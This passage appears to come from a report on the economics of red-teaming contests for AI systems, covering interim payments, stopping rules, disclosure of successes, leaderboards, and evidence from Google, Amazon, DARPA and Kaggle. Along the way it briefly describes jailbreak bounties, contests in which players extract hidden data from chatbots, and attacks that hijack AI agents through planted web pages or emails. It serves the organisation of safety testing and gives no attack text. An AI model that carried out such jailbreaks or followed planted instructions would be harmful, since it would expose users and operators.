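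If half of the ten were shirking, people searched for only 20 participant-weeks, and the true probability of a missed break is about 27 per cent. Anthropic's first large bounty suggests that half is a realistic share. If a missed break would cost her company $200,000, the expected loss from launching is about $24,000 if everyone searched and $54,000 if half did. An organiser who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the probability of a missed break at about 20 per cent.

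The result depends just as much on the success rate, which nobody observes. If the break is subtle and a week of search finds it only 2 per cent of the time, 40 honest participant-weeks leave the probability that a break exists at 31 per cent. The starting probability matters too. A regulator who was 90 per cent sure that a break existed should still be about 55 per cent sure after the same search.

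An organiser can use the formula in reverse to decide how much search to buy. At a 5 per cent success rate, it takes about 59 participant-weeks to get from 50 per cent down to 5 per cent, and about 92 to get down to 1 per cent. If she expects half of the participants to shirk, she has to pay for twice as many participant-weeks.

### When to give up

In the ten-person example, with a find worth $200,000, the efficient stopping probability (cost divided by success rate times value) is:

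$1,000 / (0.05 × $200,000) = 10 per cent

People who start from 50 per cent would reach it after about 44 participant-weeks. If the organiser can stop only at the end of a week, she should stop slightly sooner, because ten people searching at once will sometimes find the same break.

The table shows the contest week by week, using a 5 per cent chance of success in each whole week. It assumes that she pays the final prize even if she gives up, and that each participant is then equally likely to get it.

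| Week | Probability of a break at the start | Value of the week's search to the organiser | Smallest prize that keeps all ten searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $40,100 | $54,100 |
| 2 | 37% | $30,100 | $72,200 |
| 3 | 26% | $21,200 | $102,500 |
| 4 | 18% | $14,200 | $153,100 |
| 5 | 11% | $9,100 | $237,500 |

Each week costs her $10,000 in interim payments, so she should give up after the fourth. The payments still make her stop at about the right time.

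The prize must be large enough to keep people working until then. Someone who skips a week saves $1,000 and risks losing the prize to a rival, but a rival can win only if a break exists. As people come to doubt that one does, they worry less about a rival finding it first, so the smallest prize that keeps them working is the earlier minimum of $27,000 divided by the probability that a break exists.

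A prize of $54,100 is therefore just enough for the first week and too small for the second. Participants who expect this have less reason to search even in the first week, since finding a break would end their chance to collect $1,000 a week for doing nothing. The $27,000 prize that works when everyone is sure a break exists wouldn't draw full effort at any point.

The organiser would have to offer about $153,000 from the start to get four weeks of full effort. With interim payments, the contest would cost her about $184,000 on average and have a 44 per cent chance of producing a find worth $200,000. She would lose about $97,000 on average unless she could recover some of the rent or valued the null result at that much.

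If the organizer pays the prize only when somebody finds a break, she gains by rejecting a valid one. Raising the prize each week gives participants who expect the increase a reason to put off searching.

Compressing the search into less time helps more. Twenty people can do 40 participant-weeks of work in two weeks, and they learn about each other's failures only once during the search. This lowers the smallest prize to about $122,000 and the total cost to about $155,000. Because that is still expensive, an interim-payment contest is much better suited to a system that almost certainly has a break than to one that may not.

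Suspicion of shirking can also keep a contest going too long. If the organiser believes only five of the ten participants are searching, she will put the probability after four weeks at 26 per cent. Another week of search by those five is worth about $11,900 to her, so she will pay $10,000 for it, and half of that money will go to the five she suspects of shirking.

### Announcing success or hiding it

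An organiser can control how much participants learn from each other's failures, though she can't change the odds that a break exists. Halac and colleagues compare public contests, which announce each success immediately, with hidden ones, which announce nothing until the end. They also compare giving the whole prize to the first finder with splitting it equally among everyone who succeeds by the deadline.

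Suppose two participants can each search for two weeks. There is a 50 per cent chance that a break exists. If it does, a week of search finds it half the time. A week of search costs $900 and the prize is $10,000. In each of the four contests, both participants search in the first week. The table shows what a second week of search is worth to a participant who found nothing in the first.

| Contest | Value of searching in week two | Does he search? |
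|---|---|---|
| Public, first finder takes all | $750 if his rival also failed | No |
| Hidden, first finder takes all | $625 | No |
| Public, equal shares | $750 if his rival also failed | No |
| Hidden, equal shares | $1,042 | Yes |

In the public race, two failures lower the probability of a break to 20 per cent, and a week of search is no longer worth $900. In the hidden race, a participant doesn't know that his rival failed, and searching is worth even less to him because the rival may have already won the prize.

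When successes are hidden and the prize is split equally, the same uncertainty gives him a reason to continue. There is a one-in-six chance that his rival has already succeeded. If so, the break certainly exists, and he has an even chance of finding it and earning $5,000. The chance that at least one of them finds the break rises from 37.5 per cent in the public race to 47 per cent.

Public equal shares have no such advantage. They keep someone searching only after his rival has succeeded, when the organiser no longer needs him.

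The gain can be large. In the ten-person example, a public race for $100,000 keeps people searching until the probability falls to 20 per cent, after about 28 participant-weeks. To keep them searching until it reaches the efficient 10 per cent, the organiser would have to offer $200,000, the full value of the find. Solving Halac and colleagues' equations for a hidden shared prize of $100,000 gives about 44 participant-weeks, almost exactly the efficient amount.

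In return, she has to wait until the end, about 4.4 weeks, even if someone succeeds on the first day. The other participants also keep looking for a break she already has, which wastes about 11 participant-weeks on average.

Whether hiding helps depends on the size of the prize. Hidden sharing is best if a participant would keep searching even after learning that all his rivals had succeeded, which in this example requires a prize above $200,000. A public race is best if he would give up after learning that just one rival had succeeded, which here means a prize below $40,000. At a 50 per cent starting probability, however, nobody would search for a prize that small. For prizes between these amounts, the best contest may start as a public race and switch to hidden sharing on a date the organiser announces in advance.

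These results assume that one participant's failure makes the others less likely to expect success. If each participant tested a separate approach with unrelated chances of success, a failure would not discourage the others, so there would be no reason to hide it and a public race would always be best. Assigning people to unrelated areas therefore avoids duplicated work and removes much of the reason for secrecy.

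A real jailbreak bounty can easily become a hidden race, which draws the least effort of the four designs. OpenAI's standing bio bounty may be one, if it pays only for the first universal jailbreak and OpenAI doesn't tell the other participants when somebody wins. OpenAI could fix this by announcing that someone has won, without revealing anything dangerous.

The organiser of an interim-payment contest can't hide a qualifying find for long, because she stops the contest when she has one. Each week it continues, participants learn that nobody has succeeded, or at least that she hasn't recognised a success. They therefore become discouraged at the same rate as in a public race.

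### Silence first, announcements later

*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) studies a contest in which everyone knows success is possible and the organiser wants the most total effort she can get for her prize. Each participant can succeed once, and success may get harder the longer they search.

The best design has two phases. At first the organiser doesn't tell participants whether they have succeeded, so everybody keeps working. After a set date she tells people as soon as they succeed, and they stop while the rest continue to a final deadline. The prize is raffled, and early successes earn more tickets than late ones. For example, if an early success earns two tickets and a late one earns one, and two people succeed early and one late, the early two each have a 40 per cent chance of winning and the third has a 20 per cent chance.

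Early successes have to pay more because some people will go on working after they have succeeded. With the ten-person example's costs and a success rate that stays at 5 per cent a week, a late success has to be worth $20,000 on average. After four weeks of silence, an early one has to be worth about $24,400. Late effort is expensive because a higher reward for late success makes people want to pause earlier on, so the organiser would have to raise the early rewards too. She switches to announcements for this reason.

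This design needs a large prize, over $200,000 in the ten-person example. For smaller prizes, the equal-sharing design in *Optimal Feedback in Contests* runs in fixed-length cycles, and the contest restarts whenever a cycle ends without a success.

In red-teaming, a participant can usually see that the chatbot answered his question, so the organizer can't hide that from him. But she can withhold the judges' verdict on whether the answer was accurate and detailed enough to count. Some participants will find this maddening, especially if they are waiting for the verdict to decide whether to improve a report, and the contest model doesn't account for their frustration.

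### Milestone awards as news

When a jailbreak takes two steps, news that somebody has got past the filter can encourage or discourage the others. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir analyse both effects in a contest with two participants and two stages.

If participants doubt that the filter can be beaten, a rival's success encourages them by proving that it can, while an empty leaderboard discourages them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the filter is beatable and, if it is, each of two participants succeeds at a rate of 5 per cent a week. After ten weeks without a success, participants with a live leaderboard know of 20 failed participant-weeks and put the probability that the filter is beatable at 27 per cent. If the organiser discloses nothing, each knows only of his own ten failed weeks and puts it at 38 per cent.

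A single grand prize with no news keeps people searching for longer, so somebody is more likely to finish. But a participant may give up on the filter without knowing that his rival is already past it. The rival must then finish alone, which takes longer. Bimpikis and colleagues show that a silent period can improve on both designs. The organiser says nothing until a set date, then announces whether anyone has completed the first stage. A participant who has completed it by then earns an intermediate award, which is split if both have. They prove that this beats a grand prize when the second stage takes much longer than the first and people start out fairly doubtful.

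The award also gives participants a reason to report progress. Say someone who has beaten the filter expects to make $15,000 if he keeps quiet, and $11,000 once his rival knows the filter can be beaten. An award of $4,000 is enough to make him report, and a smaller award is enough if he thinks his rival may have beaten it too.

When everyone is sure that both stages are possible, news that someone has won the award discourages the others, because it can only mean that somebody is ahead. Hearing that nobody has won it yet is reassuring. Bimpikis and colleagues suggest announcing the standings at regular intervals, so that people who fear they are behind don't give up before the next announcement.

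*Dynamic Development Contests* (Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan, 2024) also studies organisations that get outside firms to develop something for them, such as vaccines or hypersonic missiles. In its model, two firms compete to complete two stages, both known to be feasible, and the organiser mainly wants speed. A large enough fixed reward makes both firms work as hard as they can, but a reward that rises over time achieves the same speed for 20 per cent less on average. If the organiser announces progress immediately, she needs only two reward levels. She promises a basic sum and raises it if both firms complete the first stage.

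An organiser whose budget is too small to keep firms working at full speed can get more work from a fixed reward by controlling what the firms learn. In a preprint, Khorasani and colleagues recommend that the organiser say nothing at first, then check at random times and immediately announce any progress. In the published version of *Dynamic Development Contests*, the best policy is to announce any change in the competition immediately with some probability, which never falls over time.

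Bimpikis and colleagues found that announcing on a fixed date works better than announcing at random times. The two results don't conflict, because they make opposite assumptions about whether participants doubt that a break exists. Bimpikis and colleagues assume they do, and silence before a fixed date doesn't discourage them because it isn't evidence that their rivals have found nothing. If everyone knows that success is possible, participants instead worry that they are behind, and random checks probably help because each day without an announcement slightly reassures them.

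Milestone awards and constant interim payments both pay participants before the contest ends, but only milestone awards reward effort directly. Suppose the organiser has $10,000 for one week. If it spends the money on interim payments, each of ten participants gets $1,000 whether they search or not. If it offers the money as an award for the first to beat the filter, a participant who searches gets about $400 on average, provided the filter is beatable, and one who idles gets nothing.

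Unlike interim payments, though, milestones give the organiser no reason to stop. She owes nothing for an unclaimed milestone, and she saves money by ruling that nobody reached it. A company that replaces its weekly payments with milestones should therefore set a firm end date and let an outsider decide whether someone has earned an award.

The Netflix Prize combined annual progress prizes with a live leaderboard. Bimpikis and colleagues report that most teams posted their improvements close to the annual deadline, which in effect created a silent period even though anyone could have posted earlier. MathWorks, which makes the programming language Matlab, opened its contests with a mandatory silent period called "Darkness", and participants could share their progress only later.

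### What leaderboards do in practice

The best evidence on public leaderboards comes from Kaggle, the platform OpenAI used for its gpt-oss contest. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests in which teams competed to make the most accurate predictions. Prizes averaged about $30,000, and each contest drew an average of 894 teams.

Every contest had a live leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall could not directly compare contests with and without one. They built a model of when teams submit again and when they quit, fitted it to the data, and simulated the same contests with the leaderboard hidden. They estimate that showing the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21 per cent on average and the top score by 1.7 per cent. Most of the extra submissions came from strong teams. But in about a fifth of the contests, the leaderboard lowered the top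 score.

In the same data, teams were more likely to quit the further they fell behind the leader. Just after somebody raised the top score noticeably, submissions fell by about 2 per cent overall, but teams that went on to finish in the top ten submitted about 5 per cent more. This is probably acceptable to an organiser who cares only about the best find, but one who wants many people to keep searching will lose some of them.

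Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 contests for students and showed the leaderboard in a randomly chosen half, which increased both the number of submissions and the top score. This is reassuring because the simulated results depend on the model. In a 2018 draft that used 55 contests, they had estimated that hiding the leaderboard would increase total submissions, the reverse of the later finding. In both versions, hiding it discourages strong teams and makes the results worse, so that conclusion is safer than the 21 per cent figure.

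The Kaggle evidence on leaderboards fits contests that count many breaks much better than contests for a universal jailbreak. Leaderboards helped most when submissions took a lot of effort relative to the prize and strong teams' scores varied widely, and both are probably true of hard jailbreaks. But a Kaggle team can nearly always improve its score a little, and nobody doubts that better predictions are possible. A leaderboard for universal jailbreaks might show only zeros for a month, and participants could reasonably decide to work on something else.

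A leaderboard may also change how people search. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two participants who can see each other's progress. The one behind takes risks, even when they are worse on average than steady work, and drops out once the gap is too large. A red-teaming organiser might welcome some of this risk-taking, because someone who stops rewording a familiar trick and tries something strange could find a break that the leader would have missed.

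Feedback doesn't always change how much participants spend in total. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel analyse a contest in which two players bid over two stages, both pay what they bid, and the higher total wins. The players' expected total bids equal the prize whatever the organiser tells them after the first stage. The model describes jailbreaking poorly because it leaves out luck, but the result is a reason not to expect too much from a clever announcement policy.

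*Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) proposes prizes that depend on what happens during a contest, not only on the final ranking. A 2023 draft of the paper reports that such prizes could significantly improve results, based on both a model and a randomised trial. A red-teaming organiser could, for example, add a prize for the next new technique after two weeks without one, as long as she published the rule at the start. Otherwise, participants might hold back findings in the hope that she would add money.

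### Choosing a disclosure rule for each goal

If the organiser needs only **one decisive break** and can act on it immediately, she should announce a qualifying find as soon as she has it. This suits a system already on the market, where delay leaves users exposed. If she is testing before a fixed launch date, she loses less by waiting. A hidden contest with a shared prize may then get participants to search more for the same money, provided the prize is large and they really doubt that a break exists.

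Whether and how often she should announce partial progress depends on what participants believe. If they think the system may be unbreakable, she should tell them on a set date that somebody has beaten the filter, without saying how. If they all expect it to break, the same announcement would mostly discourage those who are behind, so she should make it less often or not at all.

To get **many distinct breaks**, a sensible default is a public leaderboard that counts different techniques instead of successful prompts. She could hide it for the first week so that an early leader doesn't drive others away, though the Kaggle results give her no strong reason to. Small awards on set dates for techniques nobody has reported before would give people who are far behind something to compete for.

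If the organiser wants **evidence that a serious search found nothing**, she should keep individual failures private until the end, because participants who see each other fail will give up sooner. She mustn't encourage them by hinting that somebody is close. These models all assume that she announces her disclosure rule in advance and tells the truth, and a hint that turned out to be false would lose her participants' trust in the next contest.

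When the search ends, she should publish how many participant-weeks she can confirm, how she checked them, and the success rate she assumed. If ten experts found nothing in four weeks, the chance that a break remains could be 12 per cent or 27 per cent, and readers need these details to tell which.

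## What experience shows about pay and effort

The examples so far use mostly invented numbers, including what a week of search costs and how often it succeeds. Most measurements of how people respond to money come from ordinary bug bounties, which pay only for finds. They help an organiser set the size of a final prize, but they are much less help in deciding whether to pay people while they search.

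### What Google got for larger rewards

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most sensitive systems, but left rewards for its least important systems unchanged. The rates had barely changed since 2013, so this was an unusually clean test of the effect of higher pay. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They counted distinct, confirmed flaws rather than reports.

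The table gives monthly averages. Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of flaws found divided by the percentage change in the average reward, so a value of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number found.

| Flaws | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
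| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 to 4.7 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Multiplying the number of flaws by the average reward gives a monthly bill of about $53,000 before the rise and $202,000 after it. Each additional flaw therefore cost Google about $11,500, although the mix of flaws also improved.

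The response was strongest for the most sensitive systems, with an elasticity of 7.24. The interval around that figure is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, because flaws in those systems are rare. The published shares imply about six such flaws in the 18 months before the rise and 20 in the six months after.

Whether the money caused the overall increase is less certain. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024 and estimated 10 more flaws a month, but the interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. When they left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got a separate, newly publicised bounty that October, the total didn't rise at all. The gains in the most sensitive systems and in exceptional reports remained after this exclusion. Two other Google bounties with unchanged reward tables showed no significant rise in valuable flaws.

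The elasticities are also less precise than they look, because the average reward depends on what people happen to find as well as on what the company offers. In those two other bounties, the average rose by 76 per cent although Google hadn't changed the rates.

After rewards rose, the number of people sending a first report each month stayed about the same, but a small group of these newcomers found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Existing participants also moved towards the more valuable targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants are professionals who treat bounties as income and go where the pay is best, while others report flaws they come across while using a product and would have reported them anyway.

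The study has no record of hours worked, so it can't show whether people put in more effort or more skilled people took part. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounty programs, in which case those companies lost the work that Google gained.

For an interim-payment contest, the result supports spending on the final prize, because Google raised only its payments for finds. Google's occasional grants to its best researchers might have shown what payments to a chosen group achieve, but Wang and colleagues removed every flaw connected with grants and special events from their data. They mention only that one large grant, in December 2024, drew top researchers away from the ordinary bounty.

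Earlier work on bounties is now mostly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues say that studies such as Sridhar and Ng's 2021 analysis of data from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, were observational and had limited ability to establish causes. These studies also predate AI tools for finding bugs, as does nearly all of the Google data. Google's counts of flaws in its most sensitive systems tapered off later in 2025, possibly because people had already found the easier ones. An organiser who raises her prize may therefore see a burst of finds that doesn't last.

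### How many people really take part

In two AI contests with usable records, fewer than half of the people invited or registered were active. In Anthropic's first large jailbreak bounty, 45 per cent of the people invited were active. In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest in which players attacked practice chatbots to extract hidden data or change the chatbots' decisions. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 (43 per cent) were active, according to *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025).

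The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted people who had made a minimum number of attempts, successful or not. The HackerOne contest counted players as active only if they had solved at least one of its 11 challenges, so someone who tried for three days and failed would count as inactive. That hardly matters when the first challenge is easy, and 213 people solved the first one in this contest. In a contest for a universal jailbreak, the same definition would count nearly everyone as inactive, however hard they had worked.

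Active players usually got going quickly. Half of them solved something within about 20 minutes of first opening a challenge, and 72 went on to solve all 11. The last challenge, which needed several steps, stopped most people:

- 47 of the 217 never opened it
- 96 opened it and failed
- 74 solved it

All 124 players who finished with at least ten solves had tried the last challenge. Of the 93 with fewer, half tried it and only one succeeded. Part of this difference is automatic, since solving the last challenge adds to a player's total. But it also fits the theory that people with little chance of success don't search.

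Bozdemir and colleagues measured effort by how many times players opened a challenge. They logged 2,116 openings and 1,772 solves, totals so close that the measure mostly records success. It also counts someone who worked all night the same as someone who closed the challenge after five minutes.

Anthropic's estimate of hours is better. Dividing it among the active participants gives about 26 hours each, or 18 to 41 hours across the confidence interval. The 26-hour average is less than one full working week, although a few people probably did much more.

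The supply of skilled people may be shrinking as well. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading AI models. When the targets were chatbots, the best performer on his platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking them. Attacking an AI agent often means setting up web pages, emails or forum posts for it to read, which takes more technical skill.

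Gray Swan's community grew to about 15,000 people, measured by membership of its chat server. Fredrikson says the number would have fallen without a lot of work by his company. He sells access to this community, so he has reason to stress how hard it is to maintain. Membership is a poor guide to how many people will take part, since the 464 participants in Gray Swan's hijacking competition would be only 3 per cent of 15,000.

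If the pool of experts is small, larger rewards at one company could mostly draw the same experts from elsewhere, as may have happened at Google. Training would add people to the pool. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. A company that needs ten good participants every few months might benefit from paying for that training, even though some trainees will work on its competitors' systems.

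### Amazon paid its teams before they found anything

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge is the programme discussed here that most resembles an interim-payment contest. In its first year, 2025, Amazon chose ten university teams. Five built automated attackers, and five built AI coding assistants that had to resist them. According to Amazon's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI* (2025), each team received $250,000 in sponsorship and credits for Amazon's cloud computing service. The best attacking team and the best defending team each won another $250,000, and each runner-up won $100,000.

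Amazon therefore committed $2.5 million to rewarding participation and $700,000 to rewarding winners. In the ten-person example from earlier, the interim payments and the final prize are about the same size.

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes three tournaments and a final. Each tournament had 5,000 conversations, 200 between each attacker and each defender. An attacker scored by getting the defender's assistant to write insecure code or help with a cyberattack. Software checked for insecure code, and three security experts voted on each of the remaining conversations. The organisers reduced an attacker's score if its successful attacks resembled each other, and a defender's score if it refused harmless requests.

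All ten teams were still competing in the third tournament. That is much better than the turnout in the open contests, but the grant may not be the reason. Amazon had picked the teams for their technical plans. Czech Technical University, whose team was runner-up among the defenders, says it competed against more than 90 universities, which presumably includes all applicants. Each team also had a professor overseeing it, and there was no group of unfunded teams to compare with the ten.

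Teams with equal funding got very different results. In the third tournament, the best attacker scored 55.9 after the adjustment for similarity, and the worst scored 12.3. The scores alone can't show whether the weakest team worked less or had worse ideas.

Finds are also a poor measure of how the attackers' effort changed, because the defenders kept improving. The number of conversations in which an assistant helped with a cyberattack fell from 587 in the first tournament to 178 in the third. Meanwhile, several attackers were building more elaborate attacks that began with innocent requests and became harmful gradually, so the drop doesn't show that they were giving up.

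The tournaments also gave teams a reason to hold back their best techniques. Defenders trained on the attacks that had beaten them, so an attacker who used its best technique early would face better defences later. Sahai and colleagues report large swings in the rankings and suggest running tournaments more often or continuously and ranking teams by a weighted average, which they think would remove this incentive. An organiser who patches her system during a contest creates the same incentive, unless she credits people for attacks that worked when they reported them.

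Amazon's payments came closer to interim payments in the second year. Under its 2026 rules, Amazon may pay each team's $250,000 grant in instalments for as long as the team remains in the competition and eligible. Spread over the eight months from February to September, the grant comes to about $31,000 a month. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* (2025) also offers monthly computing credits.

It departs from Benkert and Letina's design in several ways:

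- **Stopping.** The competition follows a calendar. Amazon can move the dates, and it can cancel if something such as fraud or a natural disaster disrupts the event, but it has no general right to stop because it has seen a good enough attack.
- **The cost of delay.** The grant is a fixed total. Under true interim payments, an extra month would cost Amazon another $312,500 for ten teams. Under its rules, an extra month adds nothing to the grants.
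- **Who gets the money.** The grant goes to the university and is meant to support two full-time students and a month of the professor's salary. The students share any prize. Idling therefore wouldn't put the grant in their pockets, though it could still give them a salary for doing little.
- **Monitoring.** Amazon can demand progress reports and demonstrations, and can penalise teams that don't comply. Every team also has to submit a technical article detailed enough for others to repeat its work.

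The last two differences probably explain why Amazon can pay so much in advance. Its participants have supervisors, academic reputations and papers to write, which makes their effort much easier to observe. A company that paid anonymous jailbreakers $31,000 a month shouldn't expect them to participate as reliably.

### DARPA paid for the computing

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that 42 teams entered and seven advanced from the 2024 semifinal. In the final, the systems ran for around 143 hours. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits, a total of $945,000 across the seven teams. Team Atlanta came first, followed by Trail of Bits and Theori.

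Giving people computing instead of cash helps with interim payments, because someone who doesn't search can't easily spend it on anything else. Suppose $800 of the $1,000 weekly search cost in the ten-person example goes to running AI agents. If the organiser provides that $800 as credits that work only on her test system and pays the other $200 in cash, a shirker gains $200 a week instead of $1,000. The smallest prize falls from $27,000 to about $5,400, and the total cost from $52,000 to about $30,300.

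Each further week still costs her $10,000 when everyone searches, so she has the same reason to stop. The saving disappears if participants can resell the credits or use them for other work. It is also small when the work mainly takes a person's time, as finding the most original jailbreaks still may.

The scoring rules also penalized withholding findings, a problem discussed earlier. A finding earned full points if a system submitted it immediately and half if it waited until the last minute. All seven finalists built their systems to submit as soon as they could. They might have done so anyway, and no version of the contest ran without the rule for comparison.

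The organisers also imposed a mild penalty for inaccurate submissions. A system whose submissions for a piece of software were right half the time lost 6 per cent of its score on that software, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. This discourages junk submissions without making participants afraid to send in a finding they doubt.

The final had 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written so that the AI models couldn't have seen them in training. Because the flaws were known, the organisers could measure what each system missed as well as what it found, which an ordinary bounty can't do. Eight of the challenges had no planted flaw and were included only to see whether the systems would find unknown ones.

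In other respects the contest was very different from Benkert and Letina's model. It had a fixed length, it rewarded many findings and repairs, and machines did the searching. Nobody could shirk once the final began. Any hidden effort came earlier, while people were building the systems.

DARPA's staged approach is still worth copying. DARPA gave the large computing budgets only to teams that passed the semifinal, and the semifinal exposed faults in the rules. Teams that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them were at a disadvantage because they had to prove each flaw themselves. In the final, the organisers tested every repair against proofs from all the teams. They also held three unscored rounds first. Zhang and colleagues say that it would have been unrealistic to perfect the design in advance, and an organiser trying interim payments for the first time should also expect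 the first design to have faults.

### What laboratory experiments can add

Two experiments bear on parts of the design, though neither combined interim payments with an organiser who could stop at any time. In Fullerton and colleagues' experiment, students could keep money they didn't spend on searching, but the contest had a fixed number of periods. In a 2015 experiment, Ho and co-authors varied bonuses for people doing small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, larger bonuses worked if people believed that more effort would improve their results. If that holds for red-teaming, a larger prize won't draw much more effort from participants who think the system is unbreakable.

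The organiser's part of the design would be easy to test in a laboratory. A student could play the organiser while a computer plays five searchers, each drawing a random number between 0 and 999 in every round. When the student stops, she earns points equal to the best number so far, minus a fixed prize and any payments she has made to the searchers.

If she pays each searcher 10 points a round, then under the stopping rule from earlier she should continue until the best number reaches about 843. If she pays 20, she should stop at about 767, and if she pays nothing, she should never stop while a better number is possible. An experimenter could test in an afternoon whether people follow this pattern. Real organisers face pressures that students don't, such as a launch date, but if students with perfect information stop at the wrong time, a company probably will too.

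### A trial an organiser could run

A field trial could test whether experienced red-teamers keep searching when they also receive interim payments. An organiser could recruit participants first and then randomly assign them to contests with or without interim payments, keeping the expected budget the same. If she advertised the two contests separately, the payments might attract different people, and she couldn't tell that effect from a change in effort.

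She should assign whole contests, since each person's effort depends on what rivals are doing. Short contests keep the cost down. At $1,000 a week, a day of search is worth $200. She could plant a flaw that one day of honest search has about a 5 per cent chance of finding, and put ten people in each contest:

- **Interim payments:** everyone receives $200 a day, and the final prize is $8,000.
- **Race:** nobody receives daily payments, and the first to find the flaw wins $13,000.

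If everyone searches, a contest lasts 2.5 days on average and costs about $13,000 in either arm. The smallest prize that should keep people searching in the first arm is $5,400, so $8,000 leaves some margin. In the simplified model, both arms therefore draw full effort. If the interim-payment arm draws less effort than the other, the temptation to idle is stronger than in the model. If it draws more, people probably value the steady income or distrust a small chance of a prize.

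The main measure of effort should be the share of participants who search actively on the first day. Every contest lasts at least that long if the organiser announces results only in the evening. Later days are harder to compare because the contests with the most effort tend to end first. The organiser should define "active" beforehand, for example as two hours of logged attempts that cover at least three different approaches, and count anyone who never logs in as inactive. She should also tell participants in both arms that the logs won't affect their pay.

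A second, easier planted flaw can reveal whether logged activity is real searching. Triggering it shouldn't end the contest or earn anything, but the logs can record who does. Suppose a person who searches honestly for a day has an 80 per cent chance of triggering it. With 150 people in each arm, about 78 would trigger it in an arm where 65 per cent were searching, and about 54 where 45 per cent were. If one arm logged far more activity than the other but triggered the flaw no more often, the extra activity probably wasn't real searching.

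**How many people.** Take 45 per cent as the starting point, which is close to the share in both open contests. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 65 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs:

7.85 × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.20² ≈ 93 people

People in the same contest will resemble each other because they face the same rivals and the same system. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, to 135. That requires 14 contests of ten people, plus one more contest in each arm to allow for the small number of contests. The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

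| Active share, one arm and the other | Correlation within a contest | Contests per arm | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 75% | 0.05 | 7 | 140 |
| 45% and 65% | 0.05 | 15 | 300 |
| 45% and 65% | 0.20 | 28 | 560 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.05 | 58 | 1,160 |

The 300-person version would cost about $390,000 in payments if everyone searched. If half the people in the interim-payment arm idled, its contests would last longer and the total would be closer to $450,000. That is more than Gray Swan's largest prize pool, but several companies could share the cost and the results.

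Recruiting 300 people may be harder than raising the money, since that is nearly two thirds of the number who took part in Gray Swan's hijacking competition. The organiser could put each person in both arms, in random order, although people would bring what they learned in the first contest to the second. She would also need several versions of the target, used equally in both arms, so that participants couldn't pass the answer to friends in other contests.

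How people search over three days in such a trial may not predict what they do in the sixth week without a find, when the payments are most tempting. The trial also wouldn't test how well the organiser judges whether a find is good enough to stop for, because she already knows where the planted flaw is. A smaller pilot with seven contests in each arm could come first. It would detect only a very large difference, but it would give the organiser an estimate of the correlation within contests. That correlation is now a guess, and it can nearly double the number of people she needs.
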